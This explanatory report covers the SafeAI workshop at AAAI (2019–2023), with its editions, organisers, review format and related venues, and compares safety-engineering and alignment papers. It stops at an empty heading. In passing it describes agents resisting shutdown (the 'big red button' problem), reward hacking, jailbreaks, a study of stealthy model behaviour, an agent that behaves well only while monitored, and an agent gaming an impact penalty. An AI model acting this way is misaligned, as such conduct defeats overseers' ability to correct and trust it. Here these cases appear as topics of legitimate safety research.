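# SafeAI, the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety: its place among AI safety venues and its influence

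## What was SafeAI, and who ran it?

SafeAI, the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, was a yearly meeting for research on how to make AI systems safe. It took place five times between January 2019 and February 2023, always alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. Some organisers came from organisations that build or study safety-critical machines, such as the defence company Lockheed Martin, and others came from groups concerned with the long-term risks of AI, such as the Future of Life Institute. SafeAI is separate from the "Safe AI" workshop that the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) has hosted since 2025.

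A workshop here is a one- or two-day meeting on a single topic that researchers organise as part of a larger conference. In its call for workshop proposals for the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) expects about 25 to 65 people at each. Organisers submit a proposal of two to four pages, and AAAI selects workshops afresh each year and provides the rooms. AAAI publishes the fully reviewed papers from the conference's main track in its official proceedings, but workshop organisers have to publish theirs elsewhere. SafeAI used CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings.

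One of the two fields the workshop drew on was safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in systems such as aircraft, trains and cars and showing that the risk is acceptably low. For example, Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020) report in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* that one paper at the 2020 edition proposed a classification of the ways a machine-learning component can contribute to a hazard. An engineer could use such a classification in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

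Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than today's. In the "big red button" problem, for example, a learning agent rewarded only for finishing a task can learn to prevent people from switching it off, because it collects no reward while it is off. The 2019 edition of SafeAI included a paper on this problem, according to *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019).

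### Aims

The organisers opened the first SafeAI call for papers by claiming that safety in AI should be a design principle and not an option. They argued that designers face trade-offs between levels of safety, ethical standards and degrees of liability, and can only judge these trade-offs by considering the technical and ethical sides of the problem together. They wanted to connect short-term with long-term issues, operational questions with policy, and industry with academia.

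The call listed a deliberate mix of 18 topics. They ranged from safety standards, certification and experience with cars, robots and health care to corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down), reward hacking (when a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend) and the safety of artificial general intelligence. The call also included eight guiding questions, such as what gaps remain in existing methods for making machine learning safe, and how a system's capability and generality affect its safety.

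These aims hardly changed in five years. The 2022 SafeAI call repeated the 18 topics and the eight questions, and the questions appear again in the preface to the final proceedings, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023). None of them mentions language models. Full papers for that last edition were due on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so every paper in the series predates the surge of public interest in chatbots.

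One of the co-organising institutes was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which studies threats to the survival of humanity. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), the purpose of the meetings was to "embed safety in the wider field" and give good safety research somewhere to appear. For the 2020 edition, the organisers also set out to support an "AI safety landscape" initiative, an attempt to map the field's needs and challenges and the state of its research and practice.

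### The five editions

The AAAI workshop reports cover the first two editions. The 2021 figures come from the preface by Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, and the 2022 figures come from the schedule on the workshop's website (SafeAI, *Program*).

| Edition | Place and date | Submissions | Accepted | Full papers as share of submissions | Overall acceptance | Source |
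|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Honolulu, 27 January | 33 | 12 full papers, 10 short papers (posters) | 36% | 67% | Barash and colleagues |
| 2020 | New York, 7 February | 45 | 13 full papers, 2 talks, 15 posters | 29% | 67% | Bang and colleagues |
| 2021 | Online, 8 February | 44 | 13 full papers, 1 talk, 11 posters | 30% | 57% | Espinoza and colleagues |
| 2022 | Online, 28 February to 1 March | unknown | 16 papers, 12 posters | unknown | unknown | SafeAI |
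| 2023 | Washington DC, 13–14 February | 48 | 17 full papers, 11 posters | 35% | 58% | Pedroza and colleagues |

Barash and colleagues give the 2019 acceptance rate as 39%, but 12 papers out of 33 is 36%, the figure in the table. Thirteen papers would make 39%, so this may be a counting error. The overall rate of 67% for that year is calculated from their figures, and the total of 22 papers matches CSER's.

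The published proceedings for 2022 contain four fewer papers and posters than the programme, probably because the organisers let authors leave accepted papers out. *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*, on the bibliography site dblp, lists 14 papers from the regular sessions and 10 posters.

In the four years with a known count, the organisers accepted 105 of 170 submissions (62%), 55 as full papers (32%) and the other 50 as posters or talks. Submissions rose by a third after the first year and then stayed between 44 and 48. The programme grew more than submissions did. The first three editions each took a day, AAAI listed the fourth as a day and a half, and the fifth ran for two days with nine sessions of papers. Part of the extra time went to invited sessions, including some by research programmes such as Confiance.ai, a French-led effort to build tools for trustworthy AI in industry.

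### Organisers

Ten people helped to organise at least one edition.

| Organiser | Employer at the time | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| Huáscar Espinoza | CEA LIST, then ECSEL JU | 2019–2022 |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Universitat Politècnica de València | 2019–2023 |
| Xiaowei Huang | University of Liverpool | 2019–2023 |
| Mauricio Castillo-Effen | Lockheed Martin | 2019–2023 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge | 2019–2022 |
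| Xin Cynthia Chen | University of Hong Kong, then ETH Zurich | 2020–2023 |
| Richard Mallah | Future of Life Institute | 2020–2023 |
| John McDermid | University of York | 2020–2023 |
| Gabriel Pedroza | CEA LIST | 2022–2023 |
| Andreas Theodorou | Umeå University | 2023 |

CEA LIST is a laboratory of the French atomic energy commission that works on digital systems, and ECSEL JU was a European Union partnership with industry that funded electronics research. McDermid is a safety engineer. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, especially AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh provided the link to CSER.

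The engineering side seems to have led the workshop. Espinoza was listed first among the organisers from 2019 to 2021 and Pedroza in 2022 and 2023, and both worked at CEA LIST at the time. The link to the long-term-risk groups also weakened at the end, as Ó hÉigeartaigh was no longer an organiser in 2023. SafeAI's *Committees* shows that Pedroza, Huang, Chen and Theodorou formed the organising committee that year, while Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen, Mallah and McDermid moved to a steering committee. Mallah was then the only person from a long-term-risk organisation in either group.

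The reviewers were a similar mixture. The 2021 programme committee included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, both known for their work on alignment. It also included people from Renault, NVIDIA, Intel and the British safety consultancy Adelard.

### Review and session format

Authors could submit a full technical paper of six to eight pages, a shorter position paper, or a one-page proposal for a talk. According to the calls, two or three members of the programme committee would review each paper, and according to the 2021 and 2023 prefaces, every submission had at least two reviewers. Review was single-blind, so reviewers knew who the authors were but not the other way around, though authors could choose to submit an anonymous version. For the 2022 edition, the organisers set the decision date for 6 December 2021, only 17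 days after papers were due on 19 November.

Publication on CEUR-WS was permanent but put few other restrictions on authors. Conference organisers usually call proceedings archival when authors cannot publish the same paper elsewhere as new work. The organisers of the 2022 edition told authors that CEUR-WS was archival only in the sense that nobody could remove a paper once it was published. Authors kept their copyright.

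SafeAI's most distinctive feature was its session format. In 2019 and 2020, the speakers in each session gave short pitches and then formed a panel to discuss the individual papers and what they had in common. By 2021, sessions had three fixed roles, which Espinoza and colleagues described in their preface. The chair introduced the speakers and kept time, each presenter had ten minutes, and a discussant critically reviewed all the papers in the session and joined the debate that followed. Poster authors got a two-minute pitch.

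The 2022 programme gives an idea of how much time this left for criticism. The session on safe reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) had four papers, three discussants and 70 minutes. If each speaker took ten minutes, half an hour remained for the discussants and the debate, much more than the few minutes of questions that normally follow a conference talk. But the discussants were not always outsiders. Huang was one of two discussants for the session on robustness and had co-written one of its four papers.

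The organisers expected disagreement. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) warned that at a meeting with so many perspectives, people could criticise any paper harshly, because most authors would have missed something that mattered to somebody else. They asked the audience to "be critical, but temper your criticism with constructive discussions". One reason given for the format, in a call for papers for the sister workshop, AISafety, was that debate keeps people awake through a long day of talks.

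### AISafety, the sister workshop

AISafety took place at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), another large general conference on AI. The first edition was in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019, less than seven months after the first SafeAI. Four of the five SafeAI organisers were among the eight editors of its proceedings, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019). With one workshop in the winter and one in the summer, the group could offer authors two deadlines a year. The organisers seem to have thought of the two as a single enterprise. Their preface to SafeAI 2023 describes its questions as the main topics of "the series of AISafety workshops", although this wording could have been copied from another document.

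In August 2023 AISafety merged for one edition with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, and the joint workshop was again held in Macao. *Proceedings of the IJCAI-23 Joint Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 editors, including all eight people who had organised SafeAI that February.

The next year's edition, on 4 August 2024 in Jeju, South Korea, was much smaller. It accepted eight of 11 submissions (72%), according to Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*. SafeAI had received 48 submissions a year and a half earlier. By 2024 the organisers had added a question about how to safeguard generative AI and large language models, and two of the eight papers dealt with machine-generated or unusual text. Pedroza and colleagues do not explain why there were so few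 submissions, but the distance to Jeju and competition from other venues may have contributed.

### After 2023

SafeAI seems to have lapsed after the Washington meeting. AAAI's list of workshops for February 2024 does not include it, but that list skips a few numbers and may be incomplete. The 2025 list is firmer evidence, since AAAI (2024) names 49 workshops and SafeAI is not one of them. AAAI still covered the subject in 2025, with workshops on AI governance and alignment, on datasets and evaluators for AI safety, and on preparing for a world with superintelligence, and with a special track on alignment at the main conference.

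No announcement explains the gap. The series' home page, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still shows the dates for the 2023 edition and has no closing notice. All eight organisers were still active in the field, running AISafety in the summer of 2024. Because every AAAI workshop needs a new proposal each year, a series can stop without anyone deciding to end it. AAAI's lists do not show whether AAAI turned down a proposal for a sixth edition or the organisers never submitted one.

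## How did SafeAI compare with other venues for AI safety research?

In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), Dean, Gilbert and colleagues compared young subfields of AI and noted that AI safety had no conference of its own. They added that safety workshops and panels had become a regular part of larger conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. SafeAI was one of those workshops. Researchers now have many more venues for safety work, but most cover only part of what SafeAI covered.

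### Workshops at NeurIPS and ICML

The venues most like SafeAI in form are the workshops at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), two of the largest meetings in machine learning. NeurIPS hosted a general ML Safety Workshop in December 2022, two months before the last SafeAI. More recent workshops tend to cover one branch of the subject. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, list workshops on technical AI governance, the failures of AI agents, mechanistic interpretability (working out how a neural network's internals produce its behaviour) and pluralistic alignment (aligning AI with people whose values differ). The workshops NeurIPS (2026) accepted for 11 to 13 December 2026 include ones on language-model security, trustworthy evaluation, the verification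 of agents and child safety. Judging by their titles, none of the 146 workshops at the two conferences covers AI safety as a whole.

Some of these workshops do try to connect separate communities, as SafeAI did. Trustworthy AI for Good, which is on both lists, is for safety researchers and people who work on policy or social good. ICML explains in its workshop descriptions that the safety community often studies what an individual model can do, while the other group studies what models do across whole populations. SafeAI's engineering side is closer to a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on "safe-assured" robotic systems, including self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots in safety-critical use.

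Workshop slots at ICML and NeurIPS are now hard to get. Neu and Paquette, who chaired the ICML workshops, received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44 (18%). They used no outside reviewers. They first cut the list to about 70 proposals, all of which they thought would have made great workshops, and then compared those on similar topics side by side. They said the final choices partly reflected their personal taste as scientists. They also decided case by case whether to let a team repeat its workshop or give the topic to a new group. NeurIPS recruited 353 reviewers, assigned at least two to each proposal, and accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals (22%) across three cities. A team like SafeAI's, with much the same programme every year, could not count on a place at either conference.

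These workshops can also serve a different purpose from SafeAI's. According to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the workshop is non-archival and welcomes work at any stage, even papers that ICML has already accepted for its main conference. Authors go there to discuss their work with specialists and can publish it elsewhere. SafeAI also let authors publish elsewhere, but it produced proceedings every year.

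A more private series of meetings is held alongside the same conferences. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, held its *San Diego Alignment Workshop* on 1 and 2 December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS. The programme committee included researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the workshop consisted of talks, breakout discussions and one-on-one conversations. At the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, sessions were off the record by default. This may help employees of AI companies speak freely, but outsiders learn much less from such sessions than they could from SafeAI's published papers.

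### SaTML

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is a full conference. The engineering society IEEE held the fourth edition in Munich from 23 to 25 March 2026, for researchers and practitioners from universities and industry. Its call for papers covers attacks on machine learning, defences, verification, privacy, forensic analysis, fairness and interpretability. Authors can also submit position papers, papers that organise existing knowledge, and proposals for competitions (IEEE SaTML, *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

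SaTML has its roots in computer security. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) describes it as a conference about understanding the vulnerabilities of machine-learning systems, and one of its two programme chairs, Konrad Rieck, leads a research group on machine learning and security at BIFOLD, a Berlin institute. Security researchers typically assume an opponent who is trying to make a system fail, while safety engineers worry just as much about failures that nobody intends, such as a camera misreading a sign in low sun. SafeAI took papers on both kinds of failure. It also invited work on certification and artificial general intelligence, neither of which is among SaTML's listed topics.

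### FAccT and the divide between safety and ethics

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is one of the two main venues for research on AI ethics. Like SafeAI, it started small. Dean and colleagues trace it to an ICML workshop that grew into an independent conference within a few years. They consider it a strong centre of interdisciplinary work that combines computer science with legal ideas such as the right to contest a decision. FAccT published 942 papers from 2018 to mid-2025, or about 118 a year. That yearly average is higher than the total SafeAI accepted over the four years for which its papers were counted.

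SafeAI's organisers regarded ethics as part of their subject, and the workshop's home page lists "ethically aligned design" next to safety engineering, regulation and standards. Most of the literature keeps ethics and safety apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences, FAccT and AIES (the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society). Safety had no comparable conference, so they added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an older collection of peer-reviewed work.

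A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the concerns of both fields. Papers that scored below 3 on both scales counted as disengaged, and these made up 95.4% of the total. Of the other 163, 72 combined concerns from both fields without engaging with the other field's arguments, 32 engaged with those arguments mainly to reject them, and 59 scored high on both scales. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

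The two fields have more in common than this suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used titles and abstracts to classify the risks and remedies that each paper dealt with. Both fields work on interpretability, flawed benchmarks, weak governance and ways to learn what people value, but they often approach the same problem differently. On interpretability, ethics researchers tend to ask whether people affected by an automated decision get an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers look inside the model to monitor or control it. The fields overlap most directly on whose values an AI system should follow, and hardly at all on technical robustness. None of the 59 papers that scored high on both scales dealt with resistance to attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

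The 95.4% figure is rough and probably makes the divide look more deliberate than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a technical paper that had no reason to mention the other field could get the same score. They checked by hand all 172 papers that the model first placed outside the disengaged group, but only 100 of the thousands inside it, so they may have missed some papers that did engage. Their agreement with the model was modest at first (0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

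Roytburg and Miller (2025) found a similar divide in co-authorship. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences, including FAccT, AIES, SaTML and AAAI. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Of the researchers with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, but this is weak evidence of bridging because a single keyword from the other field was enough to make a paper mixed. Neither study separates safety engineers from alignment researchers, the two groups that SafeAI brought to one meeting, so neither measures the gap between them.

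### Safety-engineering venues

SafeComp, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, dates from 1979. Its 45th edition took place in Valencia from 22 to 25 September 2026, with eight workshops running in parallel on the first day. One was the ninth International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE), which has outlasted SafeAI. Others covered system assurance, dependable AI in embedded devices and people's over-reliance on AI in safety-critical work.

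WAISE has a stricter publication process than SafeAI had. At least three independent reviewers assess each full paper, while SafeAI promised at least two. Full papers at WAISE run from 6 to 12 pages, and accepted papers appear in a volume of workshop proceedings under Springer's rules. The audiences differ even more. WAISE introduces AI to people who already know what a safety case is, whereas SafeAI presented safety cases at a conference of AI researchers, many of whom had probably never needed one.

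The workshop on Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains (SAIAD), part of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), has a narrow focus despite its name. Most of the ten papers in *7th Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* (2025) are about how machines perceive their surroundings. One tests whether software can still recognise traffic signs under shadows and patches of light, and another is about making laser-based object detection more reliable in bad weather. The papers appear in CVPR's workshop proceedings.

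SafeAI's home page listed three related workshops: SAIAD, WAISE and its sister workshop, AISafety. It did not mention the NeurIPS workshop or any ethics venue. This suggests the organisers felt closest to the engineers, even though their call for papers was much broader.

### AAAI's main conference

Since SafeAI's last edition, AAAI has run special tracks on safety at its main conference. The 2024 track covered safe, robust and responsible AI, and a track on AI alignment followed in 2025 and 2026. A special track has its own topics and chairs, but its papers are submitted through the conference's regular procedure and appear in the official proceedings.

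In its call for the 2026 track, AAAI (2025) aimed to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". The eight topics were value alignment, oversight and control, robustness and security, interpretability, governance, superintelligence, evaluation, and public participation in choosing the values that AI systems follow. Reviewers judged each paper on its relevance to alignment, its engagement with earlier alignment research, the novelty of its method or analysis, and the quality of its evaluation. The second criterion could hinder a safety engineer whose work on, say, train control builds on a different literature. Unlike SafeAI's call, the track's list of topics does not mention standards or certification.

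The track is also much larger than SafeAI was. AAAI (2026) published about 100 of its papers in a separate volume, compared with the 17 full papers at the last SafeAI. Most of the titles concern language models, and hardly any mention hazards or safety cases. Many are about jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) or about training models on human preferences. A few deal with governance, such as one on reporting systems for AI incidents. Others have little obvious connection with alignment, such as a test of how well models write Chinese essays.

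For 2027, AAAI has continued the track and expanded it to ten topics. Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research have replaced superintelligence, and new topics cover human-AI interaction and the effects of many AI systems acting together. "Auditing and assurance" is a new keyword, which may attract some of the kind of work engineers brought to SafeAI. A fifth criterion rewards datasets, measurements and tools that other researchers can build on. Papers were due on 21 August 2026 and final decisions on 30 November, 101 days later, compared with 17 days for SafeAI's 2022 edition. The schedule includes a week for authors to respond to reviewers.

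Such thorough reviewing requires many people. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for the main track of its 2026 conference and expanded its programme committee to more than 28,000 people (AAAI, 2026).

AAAI still has a venue for work on assurance. *Call for Contributions* (Goel, 2026) invited papers for the third AAAI symposium on trustworthiness and risk assessment, in Arlington, Virginia, from 5 to 7 November 2026. The symposium is about safe and assured AI across a system's whole life cycle, including the people and organisations around it. AAAI therefore now covers both halves of SafeAI's programme, but at separate events in different months.

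### New conferences on AI safety

The most important new venue is the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The first took place at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or an abstract. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, reported that experts came from universities, industry, government and civil society.

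The second conference, also in Paris, ran from 24 to 26 February 2026, according to the German research institute DFKI. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. The conference is archival. AAAI Press handles the papers, assigns each a permanent identifier and requires a copyright agreement from authors.

The proceedings that IASEAI (2026) published in July contain 58 items, with a range much like SafeAI's. One paper is about homologation, the official approval a vehicle needs before it can go on the road, and another proves results about reinforcement learning with a safety filter. A third, co-written by Victoria Krakovna, a member of SafeAI's programme committee in 2021, tests whether advanced models can act stealthily. Others propose an international agreement against building superintelligence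 too early, or compare AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. The volume also includes Roytburg and Miller's study of the safety-ethics divide.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. They mention IASEAI as an effort to bring the fields together, but it covers ethics as well as safety. The Technical AI Safety Conference, a smaller event that held its third edition in Oxford on 14 May 2026, comes closer to an exclusive focus on safety. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* describes it as a free, one-day workshop that welcomes people without research experience.

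### What SafeAI offered and what it lacked

| Venue | Edition | Size | Where papers appear | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI | Washington DC, February 2023 | 17 full papers, 11 posters | CEUR-WS | Pedroza and colleagues |
| Interpretability workshop at ICML | Seoul, July 2026 | One day | Non-archival | Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop |
| SaTML | Munich, March 2026 | Three days | Conference proceedings | IEEE; Roytburg and Miller |
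| FAccT | 2018 to 2025 | About 118 papers a year | Conference proceedings | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
| WAISE | Valencia, September 2026 | One day | Workshop proceedings | SafeComp |
| SAIAD | June 2025 | 10 papers | Workshop proceedings | CVPR |
| AAAI alignment track | Singapore, January 2026 | About 100 papers | AAAI proceedings | AAAI |
| IASEAI | Paris, February 2026 | 58 items | AAAI Press | IASEAI |

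SafeAI's main advantage was that it covered a broad range of topics in a small workshop. An engineer could present a safety case there on the same day as somebody worried about superintelligence, which the narrower workshops at NeurIPS and ICML do not encourage. SaTML offers less to people who study accidents, and FAccT offers less to people who certify machines. WAISE and SAIAD serve engineers well but are unlikely to attract alignment researchers, while the AAAI alignment track serves alignment researchers but is unlikely to attract engineers. IASEAI covers as wide a range as SafeAI, but with more than 800 people it cannot easily give every paper as much attention as a small workshop can. The calls and programmes of these other venues do not mention discussants like SafeAI's.

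SafeAI had limited standing as a venue. Its papers did not count as AAAI conference papers, and they went through a quicker review than papers in the alignment track now do. It had fewer participants from law and the social sciences than FAccT, and far fewer from government than IASEAI. It also had no institution of its own and depended on a few volunteers to submit a new proposal each year. By contrast, IASEAI has a permanent association behind it, and SafeComp has run for more than four decades.

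## Did SafeAI bring safety engineers and alignment researchers together?

Safety engineers and alignment researchers both try to prevent machines from doing harm, but they tend to work on different kinds of machines. An engineer usually works on a particular system in a known setting, such as a driverless train on a regional line, and has a list of things it must not do. Alignment researchers more often study general-purpose agents, including some that nobody has built yet, and they worry that the list will be wrong or incomplete. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that engineers originally designed safety cases for deterministic systems with a clear specification. Modern AI is fundamentally different, partly because developers have to discover what a model can do.

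The two fields also expect different evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and offshore energy companies now have standards or regulations to follow, but developers of the most capable AI models have no established equivalent. Alignment researchers have often had to rely on toy simulations and theoretical arguments. The two fields also differ on the time horizon. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted strong disagreement about how likely advanced AI is to cause severe harm and whether progress might level off before it could. An engineer who has to certify a train next year does not need to settle these questions.

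SafeAI's organisers wanted to bring these short-term and long-term perspectives together. In their opening slides for the 2021 edition, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021) invited the audience to join a consortium on the AI safety landscape, so they seem to have hoped for cooperation outside the workshop too.

### What the programmes contained

The table sorts the 28 papers and posters in the 2023 programme, which Pedroza and colleagues list in their preface. The categories and counts are this report's, not the organisers'. They are based on titles alone, so someone who read the full papers might classify a few differently.

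| Category | The title is about | Full papers | Posters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance and engineering | building, monitoring or assessing AI systems, arguing that they are safe, or analysing their failures | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Robustness and attacks | hostile or altered inputs, poisoned training data, or defences against them | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Alignment | teaching a system what people want, or checking the goals it has learned | 2 | 0 | 2 |
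| Other | anything else, such as detecting unfamiliar data | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Stuart Russell co-wrote one of the two alignment papers, which was about learning a reward function from several teachers. The other was about using explanations to check a reward function. Classifying papers by author instead of subject would add a third, on attacking reinforcement-learning agents, because its co-author Dylan Hadfield-Menell had worked with Russell on whether an agent would let people switch it off. That would still be only three of the 28 papers. Robustness was as common a subject as assurance, but it isn't specific to either community.

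The invited sessions of 2023 were more balanced. Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg held a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment, and speakers from Thales, Valeo and the French atomic energy commission held one on the Confiance.ai programme. Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke on driverless regional trains, and Vincent Conitzer spoke on the foundations of cooperative AI. The organisers could invite the speakers they wanted, but could only choose papers from the submissions they received. Pedroza and colleagues do not break down the 20 rejected submissions by subject, so it is unclear whether alignment researchers submitted few papers or the reviewers rejected them.

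Alignment was more prominent in earlier years. One of the five sessions in SafeAI's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) was on "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety", and another was on automated driving. In the 2021 programme given by Espinoza and colleagues, at least four of the 24 papers and posters (17%) dealt with alignment questions. Two were about side effects, one was about agents that can modify themselves, and one was about making agents obey the law. The share in 2023 was 7%, but the numbers are so small that the drop could be chance. The 2022 ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS may also have attracted some of the alignment researchers.

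SafeAI sometimes put alignment and safety engineering papers in separate sessions, but its discussants could bring the two fields together. In 2021 the three full papers on alignment were in a session on autonomous agents, while papers on testing neural networks and assessing automated driving were in a session on assurance. In 2022 Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the session on safe reinforcement learning, and the discussants included Gabriel Pedroza of CEA LIST and Ben Bucknall, co-author of a poster on near-term AI as an existential risk factor. John McDermid chaired another session, in which Roel Dobbe, an invited speaker on system safety, was a discussant for a paper on legal responsibility for side effects. These sessions brought the fields into contact, but the published schedule lists only the participants' names, not what they said or learned.

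### A paper from the engineering side

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) wanted engineers to repeat only the parts of a safety assurance process that a change affects. For example, a company might have a safety case for the software that recognises road signs in a car, and then retrain the software on new data. Even a small change in the data can affect the model unpredictably, so the old safety case may no longer hold. Normally the company would have to repeat the whole process. In AMLAS, the method the York group had developed earlier, this means six stages, from scoping and safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment.

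In their process, developers first turn the assumptions in the original safety case into monitors. In one example, a classifier is right 87% of the time and meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours, so it would misclassify one about every 77 hours. If such objects start to appear every hour, mistakes become ten times as frequent even though the model hasn't changed. A monitor that counts the classifier's predictions could detect that the objects have become more common.

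A monitor usually has no access to the right answer, so it has to look for contradictions. If a car detects a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway, one of the readings is probably wrong. For a farm drone with a six-channel camera, engineers may know that channel 2 agrees 98% of the time when channels 1, 3 and 4 indicate a certain outcome. They can investigate if this figure changes.

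When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess how the change affects the safety case, and may then restrict where the system operates or retrain it. Developers can retrain some layers of a neural network and freeze the rest. Picardi and colleagues hoped to keep the corresponding parts of the safety case fixed as well, but did not yet know how. The paper contains no experiment, and its list of open problems includes partial assurance and the choice between collecting new data, relabelling old data and restricting the system's use.

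The approach depends on having the right safety requirements and on failures showing up as broken assumptions. These conditions are reasonable for a road-sign classifier. But an agent pursuing a goal could meet every requirement and still do damage that nobody thought to rule out, and a sufficiently capable one might behave well only while people were monitoring it. To cover such agents, the York group would need alignment research on badly specified goals and deception.

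### A paper from the alignment side

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, started from the damage that nobody thought to rule out. A designer can easily reward an agent for completing a task, but cannot list everything it should leave alone. An impact regulariser is a general penalty for changing the world:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

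Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The baseline, bₜ, is the state that would have resulted from a safe default, usually doing nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for each unit of deviation.

Choosing the baseline is hard. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. A designer can remove this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing from the previous moment onwards. But then an agent that opens the front door to go shopping gains nothing by closing it, even if the wind will knock over a vase inside. Doing nothing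 is also a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a highway, because it is unsafe.

The measure of deviation also causes problems. One measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for reducing the number of states it can still reach, so irreversible changes bring larger penalties. Another, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Lindner and colleagues argue that a designer still has to specify which changes are bad. Their example is an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ does not help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low value allows the toxic waste.

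Even with a good measure, λ is hard to set safely. Designers often start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it step by step until the agent does what they want. If the range of useful values is narrow, a single step can take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

A safety engineer could have helped with the chemical plant. Engineers normally begin by identifying hazards, then estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm from each, so they would have given toxic waste a heavy penalty from the start. They also have experience with machines that cannot simply stop, like the car on the highway. Their help would not solve the whole problem, because an impact regulariser is meant to catch harms that designers fail to anticipate.

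Lindner and colleagues did consider engineering methods. They recommended testing agents in environments that increasingly resemble the real one, and they called verifying machine-learning models particularly promising, citing work by the SafeAI organiser Xiaowei Huang. Picardi and colleagues cited 30 sources, none from alignment research.

### Papers and people that crossed over

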